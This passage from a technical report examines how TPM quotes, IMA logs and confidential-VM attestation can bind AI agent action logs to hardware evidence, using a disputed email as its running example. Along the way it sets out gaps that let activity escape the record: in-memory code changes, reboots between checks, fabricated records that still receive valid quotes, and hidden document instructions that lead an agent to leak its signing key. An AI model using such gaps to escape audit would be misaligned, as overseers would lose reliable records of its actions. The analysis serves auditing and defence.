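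5. Check that the quote covers every register the policy requires, in the right bank. If the requester selects a register that does not exist in a bank, the TPM leaves it out without reporting an error. A quote can therefore be genuine and contain no evidence about the software in question.
6. Replay the logs and compare the result with the digest. If they differ, the logs are incomplete, altered or from another boot. There is also an innocent cause. A Linux feature called kexec starts a new kernel without resetting the TPM, so the verifier needs the logs from both kernels, and the switch can lose some entries.
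7. Compare the log entries with the reference values. If an entry is not on the list, host A has loaded something that nobody approved. This could be an attack or an update that nobody has added to the list yet.

In Sokolov's experiment with an emulated TPM, the altered model register led to the verdict "Contested", and an earlier quote replayed in answer to a new nonce was "Expired". In a dispute, a contested quote is evidence that the machine was not in the state its operator claimed, but an expired quote doesn't establish whether it was.

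If all the checks succeed, they show that host A's TPM held these register values when it signed the quote. They also show that host A loaded the boot software and files listed in the logs, provided that the firmware, boot loader and kernel measured them accurately and nobody added false entries.

### When was the quote made?

A signature does not show when the TPM produced it. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish this: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers.

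With a *timestamp*, the attester signs the current time along with the evidence. It can do this without waiting for a challenge, but the verifier has to trust the clock. Many TEEs can reach only a clock outside the protected environment, which a malicious host could set to any time. A TPM has its own clock, but it counts milliseconds and stops when the power is off. If the verifier sends one nonce and compares the TPM's clock with its own, it can convert the clock values in later quotes into ordinary times until the TPM next loses power.

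When the verifier uses a *nonce*, the TPM must have signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce and before the quote arrived. The verifier can time both events itself, so host A needs no trustworthy clock. However, the verifier has to contact the machine for every check and remember each nonce until it gets a reply.

*Epoch identifiers* suit large groups of machines because verifiers don't need to keep a separate nonce for each one. A distributor regularly sends a new value to all participants, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. Verifiers accept the last few values to allow for network delays. An attacker who delays the distributor's messages to a verifier can make it accept old evidence as fresh, even if the machine has since been compromised. Protection against dropped or reordered messages does not prevent this.

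Nonces seem the best choice for checking a machine that is running now, because they require the least trust in anyone else. They are less helpful for past events. If the auditor first challenges host A in April, a month after the email, the quote will show the register values from April. If host A has not rebooted since the email, its IMA log still covers 6 March. However, IMA entries have no time field, so the log alone doesn't show whether host A loaded a suspicious file before or after it sent the email. Quotes saved at the time would narrow this down. If the file is missing from the log at the 10:00 quote and present at the 10:05 quote, IMA measured it in those five minutes.

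A recent signature can cover old measurements. Host A's firmware may have measured the boot loader weeks before the TPM signed the quote. The machine's state can also change right after the TPM signs, whichever method the verifier uses.

### After a file has loaded

A measurement identifies what a machine loaded, not how it behaved afterwards. If the approved agent follows instructions hidden in a document, its files still have the same hashes, even if it then writes false log entries.

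An attacker can also change a program in memory. The IMA documentation excludes such attacks from its threat model, because IMA measures a file only when a program accesses it. Someone who exploits a bug in the running agent can rewrite its code in memory without loading a new file, so PCR 10 stays the same and the next quote passes every check.

If one program writes to a file while another reads it, the hash may not match what the second program read. IMA marks this case by putting zeros in the log entry in place of a hash, and the verifier has to decide how far to trust the later entries.

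IMA also skips content it has already measured, so the log doesn't reliably show what is running now. Suppose host A runs the approved agent, then an altered version from the same path, and then the approved one again. The log will contain one entry for each version, with the altered one last, because the second run of the approved version adds no entry. If host A then runs the altered version again, the log will stay the same. An auditor can tell that both versions have run since boot, but not which one was running when the email went out.

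Keeping the reference values current is a lot of work, because a log can have thousands of entries and every update to the kernel, a library or the agent changes some hashes. The verifier needs the new values before the first machine installs the update, or it will report a false failure. Somebody also has to remove the old values afterwards, or an attacker could go back to a version with a known flaw and still pass verification.

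IMA can reduce the verifier's work by recording file signatures, so that the verifier can accept any file signed with an approved key, such as the Linux distributor's. The list of approved keys is much shorter than a list of hashes and changes less often. But a signature alone does not show that a version is current, and Secure Boot has the same weakness.

Neither approach works well for agents that write code. A coding agent may create and run dozens of scripts in a day, and nobody can have a reference value for a script it has just written. If the policy ignores the agent's working directory to avoid constant alarms, that directory becomes a convenient place to hide malicious code.

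### Checking again and again

Keylime addresses part of the gap after loading by repeating the check. Its program on each machine regularly sends a quote with the boot and IMA logs, and the verifier compares them with the policy for that machine. A failure can trigger an alert, and the owner can withhold certain encryption keys from a machine until it passes.

Checking quotes periodically works better than taking a series of snapshots, because the registers accumulate measurements. If someone runs an altered agent between two checks and then deletes the file, its entry stays in the log and the next check finds it, provided that the IMA policy covers the file. But if the checks are five minutes apart, the altered agent has up to five minutes to do harm, such as sending an email, before the next check.

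A reboot can hide the altered agent. Suppose host A passes a check at 14:00, someone runs the altered agent at 14:01, and the machine reboots into approved software before the check at 14:05. The reboot resets the registers and the IMA log, so the second check also passes. The reset count shows that the machine rebooted, but nothing in the new quote shows what ran before the reboot. An auditor should treat the time between the last good quote and the reboot as unobserved.

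In Keylime's threat model, the attacker controls the network and can change files and memory on the machine, but cannot corrupt the components that produce the evidence, which for IMA include the firmware, the kernel and the TPM. The model also excludes badly written policies and a compromised verifier. More frequent checks would not detect an attacker who took over the running kernel, or one who changed the agent only in memory. If the operator writes the policy and runs the verifier, an outsider still needs to receive the quotes and logs and check them independently.

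## How is a log entry tied to the hardware evidence?

To connect a log to host A's quote, the hardware has to sign a value that depends on the log. Otherwise, an operator could take a genuine quote from host A and present it with a log from somewhere else that contains an entry for email tx-23.

A logger can tie a record to the hardware evidence in four ways. It can put a hash of the record in a quote, extend a register with the log head, sign with a key that works only under approved register values, or put a hash in a TEE's report. All four let an auditor detect later changes to a record, but they differ in how much the auditor can learn about the program that produced it.

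### A hash in the quote

Whoever requests a quote can fill in one of its fields, the qualifying data. For a single record, the logger can compute

*q* = H(H(record) ‖ nonce)

and request a quote that contains *q*. The verifier, who chose the nonce, recomputes *q* from the record it receives. If someone has changed even one letter of the recipient's address since the TPM signed, the two values differ. Nobody can put the new hash in the old quote without the attestation key (AK).

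A match proves that some program gave this record's hash to host A's TPM after the verifier chose the nonce, and that the registers had the quoted values when the TPM signed.

The nonce is hard to supply for logs because no auditor is there to send one when the document agent emails a file. The firm needs an independent service to issue nonces while the agent works, because a nonce chosen by the operator doesn't show when the TPM signed.

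Sokolov also proposes a link in the other direction, in which each log entry refers to a recent attestation result. This link is weak by itself because anyone who has seen the reference can copy it into a false record. Together, the two links can establish the order of entries and quotes. If entry 23 contains the hash of one quote and a later quote covers entry 23, the entry was written between the two quotes.

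### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov tested putting the hash in the quote on one workstation, using the TPM emulator swtpm. A simulated boot extended PCRs 0 to 3, using a labelled digest in place of a model file for PCR 3.

Sokolov then made up an "action evidence package", a record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. Sokolov put the hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce in the qualifying data of a quote. A small program, standing in for the verifier, checked the signature and the qualifying data, then compared the registers with values from a known good state.

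| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Nothing | Attested |
| Different model | Extended PCR 3 with another digest | Contested: the signature was valid, but the registers did not match |
| Replay | Presented the quote from the normal run in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged record | Presented a different outcome with the quote from the normal run | Rejected |

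Only the forged record tests the link between the log and the quote. The qualifying data no longer matched, so the check failed before the program produced a result for the machine.

Sokolov lists five caveats. The experiment used an emulated TPM, which gives no hardware guarantee. The stand-in verifier did not check manufacturers' endorsements, read reference values in a standard format or issue standard results. The record was synthetic. Sokolov coined the verdict names and matched them only provisionally with the terms in draft standards, without testing the match on a real verifier's output. Each verdict had only one test, so the experiment did not cover cases such as a lapsed endorsement or a real change of model file.

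The experiment also did not test authorisation. Sokolov's scheme has three verdicts on whether someone authorised the action and three on the state of the machine. The experiment covered three of the nine combinations, all with a record that was authorised by design.

These results follow almost directly from how hashes and quotes work, so the experiment mainly confirms that existing tools can carry out the steps. In the normal run, the verdict was "Attested" even though the record was invented and no agent had done anything. Sokolov intends the verdict to describe only the machine, but an auditor in a hurry could easily read it as a verdict on the record.

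The quote also doesn't show that the model produced the recorded output. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so an auditor who runs the same model on the same input may get a different answer. Sokolov explains that reproducing the output would require the decoding settings and the state of the random number generator. It would also require a fixed numerical setup, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded.

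### Who asked for the quote?

A TPM receives its commands through the operating system and has no information about which program sent them. Suppose a script on host A, running under an account that can use the TPM, writes a record in which the employee confirms email tx-23. The script then hashes the record and requests a quote with the current nonce. The boot registers still have their approved values, and the file log still lists the approved agent, which may also be running. If IMA's policy does not cover the script, every check passes.

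A hash in a quote prevents anyone from substituting another record afterwards, but if the record was fabricated beforehand, the quote protects it just as it would protect a true one.

On Linux, one remedy is to run a logging service under its own account and give only that account access to the TPM. The agent then has to send its events to the service. The service can get the account and process that opened the connection from the kernel, so it can record the sender without relying on the agent to identify itself. The AK can also require a password that only the service has.

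These measures block a script that runs under the agent's account, but not an administrator, who can switch to the service's account or read the password from its memory.

The TPM can release the password only while a chosen register has its start-up value, which makes the password a little harder to get. The service fetches the password when it starts, then extends the register so that no other program can get the password from the TPM until the machine restarts. The password is still in the service's memory, so this helps against malware with limited privileges but not against a dishonest operator.

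### The log head in a register

If the operator dislikes a record, it can delete both the record and its quote, write a new record and request another quote with the latest nonce. Extending a register with the log head makes this harder. If *h*ᵢ is the log head after entry *i*, the logger updates a register R as follows:

Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ *h*ᵢ)

If the operator removes entry 12 of 400 and recomputes the later heads, the register still depends on the original heads. When the verifier replays the shortened log, the result will not match the register value in the next quote. The verifier can detect the removal even if nobody outside the firm ever saw an earlier head.

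Extending the register requires no signature, so it should be quicker than producing a quote, and one quote can cover any number of extensions. The verifier needs the whole sequence of heads since the register's last reset.

Any program that can extend the register can still add a false entry. It can also extend the register with random data without logging it, which makes the genuine log fail the check. An attacker can therefore ruin the evidence without being able to forge it.

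The operator could also restart host A to clear the register, extend it with the heads of an altered log, and get a new quote. The reset count would reveal the restart, but the verifier could not use the count to recover the old log.

Inside a confidential VM, this construction depends on the processor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel TDX has registers that software can extend while the VM is running. AMD SEV-SNP measures the launch but has no comparable registers for later events.

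### An early design that survives restarts

In *Continuous Tamper-Proof Logging Using TPM 2.0*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2014) designed a log that continues across restarts without help from a server. They intended it for company laptops and tablets, which might record whether an employee copies a confidential document to a USB drive, and which could restart on a plane with no network. The logger also had to keep up with frequent events and work with limited disk space.

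Their logger does not request a signature for each entry. It starts with a secret key K₁ that it shares with the verifier, and uses a new key every time:

tagᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, *e*ᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

An HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. The logger uses a new key for each entry and deletes it afterwards. If malware takes over after entry 100, it finds K₁₀₁ but cannot work backwards to K₁₀₀, so it can't change the first 100 entries without the verifier noticing. This property is called *forward integrity*. The protected entries may include those showing how the malware got in. However, the malware can compute all the later keys, so it could forge any later entry.

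The keys in memory disappear when the power goes off, so the scheme uses the TPM. According to the summary in *EmLog* (2017), a later logging design, the logger divides the log into epochs. When a new epoch begins, it *seals* the previous epoch's logs, encrypting them so that only the same TPM can decrypt them.

The design suits an employer that wants to know what happened on a laptop before malware took it over. It is less suited to the dispute over tx-23, for two reasons. The verifier also has the first key and could have forged any entry, so the tags would not convince a third party who trusts neither side. Forward integrity also protects only entries recorded before the logger was compromised, and a dishonest operator may have controlled host A from the first entry.

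### A key that works only in an approved state

A TPM can also hold a separate key for signing the log. The TPM uses the AK to sign a statement that this key is in the same TPM and has certain attributes, which can include a policy such as "PCRs 0, 4 and 7 must have these values". The TPM checks the registers whenever a program tries to use the key. If host A has started with an altered boot loader, the values don't match and the TPM does not sign.

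A valid signature on a record therefore shows that host A's registers had the approved values when the TPM signed it. The verifier checks the AK's statement once, then checks only an ordinary signature on each record. It should also confirm that the signing key can't be used with a password alone, because such use would bypass the register check.

Rezabek and colleagues use this method for a virtual TPM on a server they control. The virtual TPM's attestation key (AK) works only while PCRs 17 and 18 hold the measurements of the approved hypervisor and virtual TPM software. The physical TPM's AK also signs a digest of the virtual TPM's key, which connects the virtual key to a physical chip.

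The key's policy has to use registers that rarely change. If it included PCR 10, which covers the agent's files, the key would become unusable as soon as IMA measured a new file. In practice, a signature from this kind of key provides much evidence about the firmware and kernel but very little about the agent.

An update such as a new kernel also makes the key unusable, because it changes the register values that the TPM checks. The owner can create a new key after each update or write a policy that accepts any values signed by a chosen authority. If the operator is that authority, it can approve a malicious kernel.

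The signature also has no built-in nonce. Unless the record contains one, the TPM could have signed it at any time when the machine was in an approved state. Any program on the approved system with access to the key can use it to sign records, so the script that fabricates a confirmation could still get a signature.

### A hash in a TEE report

A TEE can narrow down which software requested an attestation report. When software in a confidential VM requests one, the processor adds that VM's measurements to the report. The software can also include its own data. In Intel TDX, the field for this data is 64 bytes long, enough for a record's SHA-256 hash and a 32-byte nonce.

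If the document agent runs in a confidential VM, a script elsewhere on host A cannot get a report with that VM's measurements. The host's administrator cannot get one either, as long as the hardware protection holds. The administrator could run the script in a second VM, but the report would contain the second VM's measurements.

The report still doesn't identify a program inside the VM. If the agent writes a script and runs it there, the script may be able to request a report too. Telling programs or agents apart within one VM requires further separation.

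The source of the logger's information also matters. *Securing Operating System Audit Logs* (2019) describes a design in which the operating system sends messages to a TEE, which holds the signing key, tracks the current block of log entries and signs each block. Once a block is signed, nobody can remove, insert or change an entry in it without invalidating its proof. But the operating system is outside the TEE and could send false messages, so the design promises to protect only logs from before the system was compromised.

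If only an agent's logger runs in the TEE, its signing key is safe, but the logger will sign whatever the agent or the host sends. Fabricating entries is much harder if the software that carries out the agent's actions, such as sending its emails, also runs in the TEE and writes the log entries itself.

The logger can create a signing key in the VM's protected memory, put the hash of the public key in one report, and sign each later record with that key. This is faster than requesting a report for every record, but the report describes the VM only at the time of the request. An attacker who later takes over the running VM can use the key, and the old report will still pass verification.

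### The cost of signing every record

Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times and reported roughly these times:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Quote, hardware TPM | 0.55 s |
| Quote, virtual TPM | 0.3 s |
| Signature, hardware TPM | 0.4 s |
| Signature, virtual TPM | 0.15 s |
| Intel TDX attestation, Google Cloud | 0.05 s |
| Intel TDX attestation, local server | 1.1 s |

The signature times come from the paper's remark that signing takes about 150 ms less than a quote. The paper calls the hardware TPM an order of magnitude slower than the virtual one, but the quote times it reports for the two differ by less than a factor of two. The large gap between the two TDX figures probably comes from how the hosts were set up, so a firm would need to measure its own machines.

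Host A takes 0.55 seconds per quote, so it can bind fewer than two records a second. Binding 1,024 records would take 563 seconds.

A *Merkle tree* lets one quote cover all of them. The logger hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 1,024 values into 512. It repeats this until one value, the root, is left:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → … → 2 → 1

The logger then puts the root in the quote instead of a single record's hash. The TPM's time comes to about half a millisecond per record, and hashing takes very little time on an ordinary processor.

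To prove that the record of email tx-23 is in the batch, the firm gives the auditor the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor combines them step by step and compares the result with the root in the quote. A tree with 1,024 records has log₂ 1,024 = 10 levels of pairs, so the proof contains 10 hashes of 32 bytes, or 320 bytes. With a plain hash chain, proving the first record could require information about all 1,023 later ones.

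The auditor doesn't need to see the other records, which may be confidential. The logger should add a random value to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short record and check the guess against its hash.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses Merkle trees on small devices for similar reasons. Adding an entry requires only hashing, and the work of verifying one grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. The paper notes that many cheap devices lack a TPM. A Merkle tree does not protect its own root, so these devices need another way to keep the root safe.

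### Before the batch is signed

Batching leaves the records unprotected for a time. If host A writes 20 records a second, collecting 1,024 takes 51 seconds. An attacker who gains administrator rights during that time can delete the records of the break-in before the logger builds the tree.

Delays of this length are normal in ordinary audit systems. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that existing systems may wait tens of seconds before protecting a batch of entries, because moving every entry to safe storage immediately slows the machine too much. It proposes a separate audit device that protects entries at a finer grain.

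The attacker can also make the delay longer by triggering a flood of events. As Yuan explains in *Faster Yet Safer*, Linux queues log messages before a secure logger receives them, and the wait grows when the system is busy. The attacker can use the extra time to gain administrator rights and change the records.

Smaller batches shorten the time a record is unprotected. If the logger requests a new quote as soon as the last one finishes, a record that just misses one quote waits 0.55 seconds for it to finish and another 0.55 seconds for its own. The record is therefore unprotected for at most 1.1 seconds, plus any time in the queue. At 20 records a second, each batch has about 11 records and each proof has at most four hashes.

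For an AI agent, it may be practical to remove the delay for important actions. For example, the mail software could hold each email until the TPM has signed the record that describes it. This would add about a second, and an agent often already spends several seconds between actions waiting for a language model. Holding emails works only if the agent has no other way to send them.

If the only copy of a signed batch is on host A, the operator could still delete the batch and its quote and produce replacements. Someone outside the firm therefore needs to receive the quotes as they are made.

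### A draft format for agent records

These constructions bind any sequence of bytes, whatever its format. Auditors also need records in a common format to compare agents from different vendors, and two proposals for one appeared in 2026.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's whole session. The format has entry types for user messages, model responses, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Identifiers link each entry to its session and its parent entry, so an auditor could trace tx-23 from the tool call back to the message that prompted it.

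The draft's first goal is to assure that a recorded conversation matches the one that occurred. Another is to use RFC 9334 evidence to show how the recording was made. The detailed requirements are more modest. Logs must be protected against modification, but a signed envelope is only one of the recommended methods, along with a stored content hash and write-once storage.

The top level of a record must contain a version number, an identifier and the session. It has no named field for attestation evidence, although the format allows extra fields and was designed to fit inside such evidence. The field for an entry's contributor can be set to "unknown", and the model identifier in it is optional. A valid record may therefore give an auditor little help in identifying which agent produced the log.

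The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. Its first version dates from February 2026 and was set to expire on 29 August 2026 unless a new version replaced it.

### TRACE

The other proposal, TRACE (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), is closer to the hardware. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to the project page for *TRACE* (2026), version 0.1 defines a record format, rules for verifying records and a way to anchor them in a public append-only registry. It supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 accelerator. In June 2026, the project called it a developer preview and warned of possible breaking changes before version 1.0.

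The page includes a sample record for a payments agent. A TEE measures the software it loads, so it can vouch directly for only one of the main fields:

| Field | Contents of the sample | What the field depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | The TEE hardware |
| Model | Name, version and a hash of the weights | The software that identifies the model |
| Policy | A hash of the policy and the mode "enforce" | The software that applies the policy |
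| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | The software that records the calls |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whoever labels the data |

If the TEE measures all the software that fills in these fields, and an auditor has examined that software, the record can be good evidence. Otherwise, the hash of the tool transcript shows that nobody has changed the transcript since it was hashed, but not that the agent made only three calls. The hash of the policy identifies the rules, but a tool call that bypassed them would leave the hash unchanged.

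The model field in the sample names one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a hash of its weights. An agent that calls a model on another company's servers can't hash the weights because it never receives them, so the provider would have to supply the hash and some evidence for it.

The project page claims that each field is "independently verifiable" without contacting the issuer. This seems true of the signature and of hashes for which the auditor has the original data, but not of a label such as "confidential". To judge the measurement, an auditor also needs the processor maker's certificates and a reference value from someone who knows what the software does.

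The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the TRACE specification and that the foundation would provide neutral governance. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work. In the announcement, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes his company's format as a common way to verify what ran, which policies were enforced and how AI systems used sensitive data. The announcement reports no independent test of the format.

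The announcement also cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is weak evidence of how many firms use it for real agents.

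## Can the evidence single out one agent on a shared machine?

A quote can show that host A's TPM signed a hash of the record of email tx-23. But host A may run fifty copies of the document agent, one for each of fifty employees, all sharing that TPM. An auditor has to distinguish the *host* (the computer), the *agent image* (the package of files from which the firm starts the agent) and the *agent instance* (one running copy). The TPM identifies the host and, with a suitable IMA policy, provides evidence that the host loaded the image. The auditor needs other evidence to identify the instance.

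### Which parts of an agent can host A measure?

An agent combines several parts, and some of them change at every step.

| Part | Measurable at load time? | What changes later |
|---|---|---|
| Code and libraries | Yes | Updates, and scripts that the agent writes |
| Model weights | Yes, if the model runs locally | Nothing, until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Yes | Details that the program adds for each task |
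| Tools | Yes, if the set is fixed | Tools added during a session, and the behaviour of remote tools |
| Memory | Only its contents at the start | New notes and stored documents |
| Credentials | Yes, the public half of a key | Renewals and withdrawals |
| Session | No | Every message, tool result and model response |

The host can combine the stable parts into one measurement, for example

*m* = H(H(code) ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(system prompt) ‖ H(tool definitions)).

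This value describes a kind of agent, so every copy of the agent has the same value. The values for its parts are also the same in every copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity, even if they behave differently in different settings.

A measurement of the session would be out of date after the next message, so the session should be recorded in the log instead. Before each call to the model, the logger can hash the *context* (all the text the model receives) and put the hash in the log entry. An auditor who obtains the text can then check what the model had received before it requested to send tx-23. For memory that lasts between sessions, the logger can hash the memory at the end of one session and again at the start of the next, then compare the two hashes. A mismatch would mean that the memory had changed between sessions.

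### Fifty copies of one image

Suppose each of the fifty copies runs in its own confidential VM and requests an attestation report. The measurements in the reports are

*m*₁ = *m*₂ = … = *m*₅₀ = *m*.

If the firm attaches copy 31's report to copy 17's log, the measurement will still match the reference value.

A separate key for each copy solves this. When copy *i* starts, it generates a key pair in its protected memory, with a private half skᵢ and a public half pkᵢ. It then requests a report with the data field

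*d*ᵢ = H(pkᵢ) ‖ nonceᵢ,

and signs its log entries with skᵢ. The fifty reports still have the same measurement, but they now contain fifty different keys.

To check the entry for tx-23, the auditor verifies its signature with pk₁₇, finds the report that contains H(pk₁₇), and checks that report's signature and measurement. If every check passes, someone with copy 17's private key signed the entry, and a VM running the approved image supplied the hash of the matching public key for its report.

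This conclusion holds only if each copy generates its key after it starts and the image's code keeps that key private. A key stored in the image would be the same in all fifty copies, and somebody who clones a running VM would copy its key too. If the document agent can run shell commands, hidden instructions in a document might cause it to read its own key and send it to an attacker. A safer design gives the key to a small separate program inside the VM that signs entries but never reveals the key.

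The software in the VM chooses what goes in the data field, so a badly designed copy could present another copy's public key. The verifier can guard against this by also asking the copy to sign the nonce with skᵢ. A copy that has only another copy's public key can't produce that signature by itself.

The auditor also needs to know what copy 17 was doing. A public key is just a number, and only the program that starts the copies may have a record of which employee each one served. If that record stays with the operator, the operator can edit it after a dispute begins. The copy could instead put its assignment in the report:

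*d*ᵢ = H(pkᵢ ‖ employee account ‖ task number) ‖ nonceᵢ.

Changing the assignment later would then require a new report. This works only if the instance receives a true assignment initially. It works less well if one instance serves several employees at once, because its software would have to keep their sessions apart and label each entry correctly.

A restart produces a new key. Before an ordinary shutdown, the old copy can sign a statement that names the new copy's key, so the auditor can follow the log from one to the other. After a crash, no such statement exists, and the auditor should treat the two copies as separate instances.

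### Credentials that all the copies share

The mail gateway's record of tx-23 is valuable because the agent doesn't control it. But if all fifty copies log in to the gateway with the same password or API key, an auditor can't match that record to one copy.

This kind of sharing seems to be common. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. A firm could put a lot of work into giving each copy its own log key and still have nothing outside the log to compare that key with.

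Copies that share a credential can also pass for each other or for many separate agents. The same paper warns that one agent identity could run as hundreds of instances to inflate its weight in a vote or a reputation system. Someone with an agent needs only more computing power to do this, while human fraudsters would have to recruit accomplices.

### Processes, virtual TPMs and confidential VMs

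A key identifies an instance only if other software can't reach it. How well it is protected depends on what separates the copies.

| Arrangement | What the evidence can pick out | Who could still impersonate a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Processes or containers under one TPM | The host and the files it loaded | The host's administrator, or malware that controls the kernel |
| A virtual TPM run by the host | One virtual machine | Whoever controls the hypervisor |
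| A virtual TPM inside a confidential VM | One confidential VM and what it loaded | Privileged software inside that VM |
| One confidential VM per agent | One confidential VM and its launch software | Other software inside that VM |
| Many agents in one confidential VM | The shared platform, which then identifies each agent | An attacker who finds a flaw in the platform |

**Processes and containers.** A container packages a program with its files and limits the program's access to the rest of the machine, but all containers on a host share its kernel. Each copy of an agent can have its own key, and the kernel can stop one copy from reading another's. The TPM adds little to this separation. IMA skips content it has already measured, so its log may look the same whether the host has run one copy of the agent or fifty.

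Software outside the agent can record what each process does. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a program on each node of a research cluster to sign evidence of an agent's behaviour and tie it to the agent's job number. This distinguishes jobs, but trusting the evidence requires trusting the program and the kernel beneath it.

Each of the fifty virtual machines can have its own virtual TPM, with its own registers and keys. If the host provides these virtual TPMs, the auditor has to trust the host, because a compromised host can undermine the isolation between them, as Rezabek and colleagues note. Such virtual TPMs are therefore poor evidence in a dispute where the host's operator is a suspect.

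Newer designs, such as Intel's vTPM and COCONUT-SVSM, run the virtual TPM inside the protected part of the confidential VM, where the host can't reach it. The hardware measures the code that contains the virtual TPM, and the virtual TPM then records what the VM loads. But these designs alone don't tie the VM to particular host software.

The verifier also needs a reference value for the code that contains the virtual TPM. Some clouds put this code in a *paravisor*, a layer between the guest operating system and the hypervisor. If the source code is public, an outsider can build it and compare the hash with the one in the report. Rezabek and colleagues say that outsiders could not do this for Microsoft Azure's paravisor before an open version called OpenHCL came out. Until then, customers could check that the hash stayed the same but not what the code did.

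With **confidential VMs**, the processor itself separates the copies and reports on each one. Intel TDX has one register for the VM's initial firmware and four more that software can extend. By convention, the first of these four covers the firmware's settings, the second the operating system kernel, and the third applications. Measurements of the agent's files would go in the third, if software in the VM takes them. AMD SEV-SNP lacks extendable registers, so a virtual TPM has to record anything the VM loads after launch.

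A TDX quote also contains an identifier unique to the processor. If the firm has enrolled host A's identifier, an auditor can recognise the host by that identifier and the copy by the key in the data field.

Putting one agent in each VM matters because the protection is mostly against threats from outside the VM. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that TDX provides little structure for separating functions within a VM.

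Giving every agent its own VM limits how many can run on a host and delays their startup. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD SEV-SNP allows about 500 confidential VMs on a host, and that each takes about 18 seconds to boot. Fifty copies would fit, but starting them one after another would take 15 minutes. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million prompts over 12 hours, the median delay before an agent could run was 1.8 seconds, about twice the delay with containers. For the slowest 1% of requests, the delay was at least 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with containers. These delays would matter little for an agent that works all day, but they would be a serious problem for a system that starts a new agent for every small task.

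### Many agents in one confidential VM

Bodea and colleagues built a system called Omega to avoid these overheads. It puts many agents in one confidential VM and separates them with privilege levels that AMD's processors enforce. A small monitor runs at the highest level and contains the virtual TPM. A management platform runs at the next level, and the agents run at the lowest. Each agent has its own memory and no direct access to the network, so it has to go through the platform to call a tool or contact another agent. The platform checks each request against a policy and records the action.

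This arrangement helps with attribution because an agent in Omega has to go through the software that keeps the log, whereas an agent in an ordinary confidential VM might send an email without logging it.

Omega's attestation has two stages:

1. **The platform.** The user sends a nonce. The platform creates a key pair and requests a hardware report that contains the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of the graphics processor's own attestation report. The user checks these once and then sends requests over an encrypted channel.
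2. **The agent's work.** The platform measures the agent's code, model, adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) and policy, and stores the results for reuse. After each request, it also measures the input, the user's policy and the output, and returns all the measurements with a new nonce.

The hardware report therefore attests to the platform, because the key in the report belongs to the platform that all the agents share. The platform then attests to the individual agent. If fifty copies of the document agent run in Omega, the processor doesn't distinguish them, but the platform does, using the identifiers it assigns when it starts them.

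An auditor who has examined the platform's code could reasonably accept this. The nonce in the second stage also links the evidence to one request, which may be more useful than knowing which copy handled it. But a flaw in the platform could affect the records of every agent in the VM, whereas if each agent had its own VM, a flaw in one would affect only that agent. Omega could reduce the dependence on the platform a little by giving each agent its own log key and certifying that key, although the platform would still have to keep the keys separate.

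Omega's threat model also excludes physical and side-channel attacks. Once Omega has measured and accepted a component, the design assumes that the component behaves as expected and doesn't defend against its later compromise.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Many firms already have a way to identify running programs. SPIFFE is a standard for naming them, and SPIRE is the main software that implements it. A SPIFFE name consists of a *trust domain*, such as the firm, and a path, such as "document-agent". The program receives the name in a short-lived certificate or token called an SVID.

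Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE determines which programs get an SVID. A SPIRE program, also called an agent though it isn't an AI agent, runs on every machine. When the document agent requests an identity, the SPIRE program looks up its properties, such as its Unix user number, its container image's hash, its service account in Kubernetes (software that manages containers) and the cloud's description of the machine. It compares these with *selectors*, the properties that an administrator has registered for each name, and issues the SVID if they match. A hostile program on the same machine therefore can't get the document agent's identity just by requesting it.

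The auditor instead has to trust the kernel and container software to report the properties truthfully, the SPIRE program to check them, and the administrator who registered the selectors. A firm could link the SPIRE program to host A's TPM, which would show where the program was running and what the machine had loaded. But a dishonest operator could still register a second program under the document agent's name.

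The paper says workload identity can distinguish thousands of instances of one agent without enrolling each one, but this is true only if something in the registration differs between them. If fifty copies of an agent have the same image hash, user number and service account, they match the same selectors and receive the same name. To tell them apart, the administrator could give each copy its own service account, or the log could record each copy's key as well as its name. Because the identity certificates (SVIDs) expire quickly, the auditor would also need a lasting record of which certificate went to which copy.

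SPIFFE is still one of the more practical options. Otsuka and colleagues rate it as the most mature standard for authenticating agents and report that the payments company Block uses it in production alongside related standards. SPIFFE could also improve the mail gateway's record. An SVID can secure the connection between two programs, but if a request passes through several services, the last one can identify only the service that contacted it directly. A draft called AIMS adds a signed token to each request. The agent signs the request's method, address and time together with a nonce, so a thief can't use the token for another request.

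If copy 17 used the key from its attestation report to sign this token, the gateway could store the signature beside its record of tx-23. The auditor would then have evidence from outside the agent that linked the email to a particular copy. The draft was far from finished when the paper came out in April 2026, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

### Which model did the agent use?

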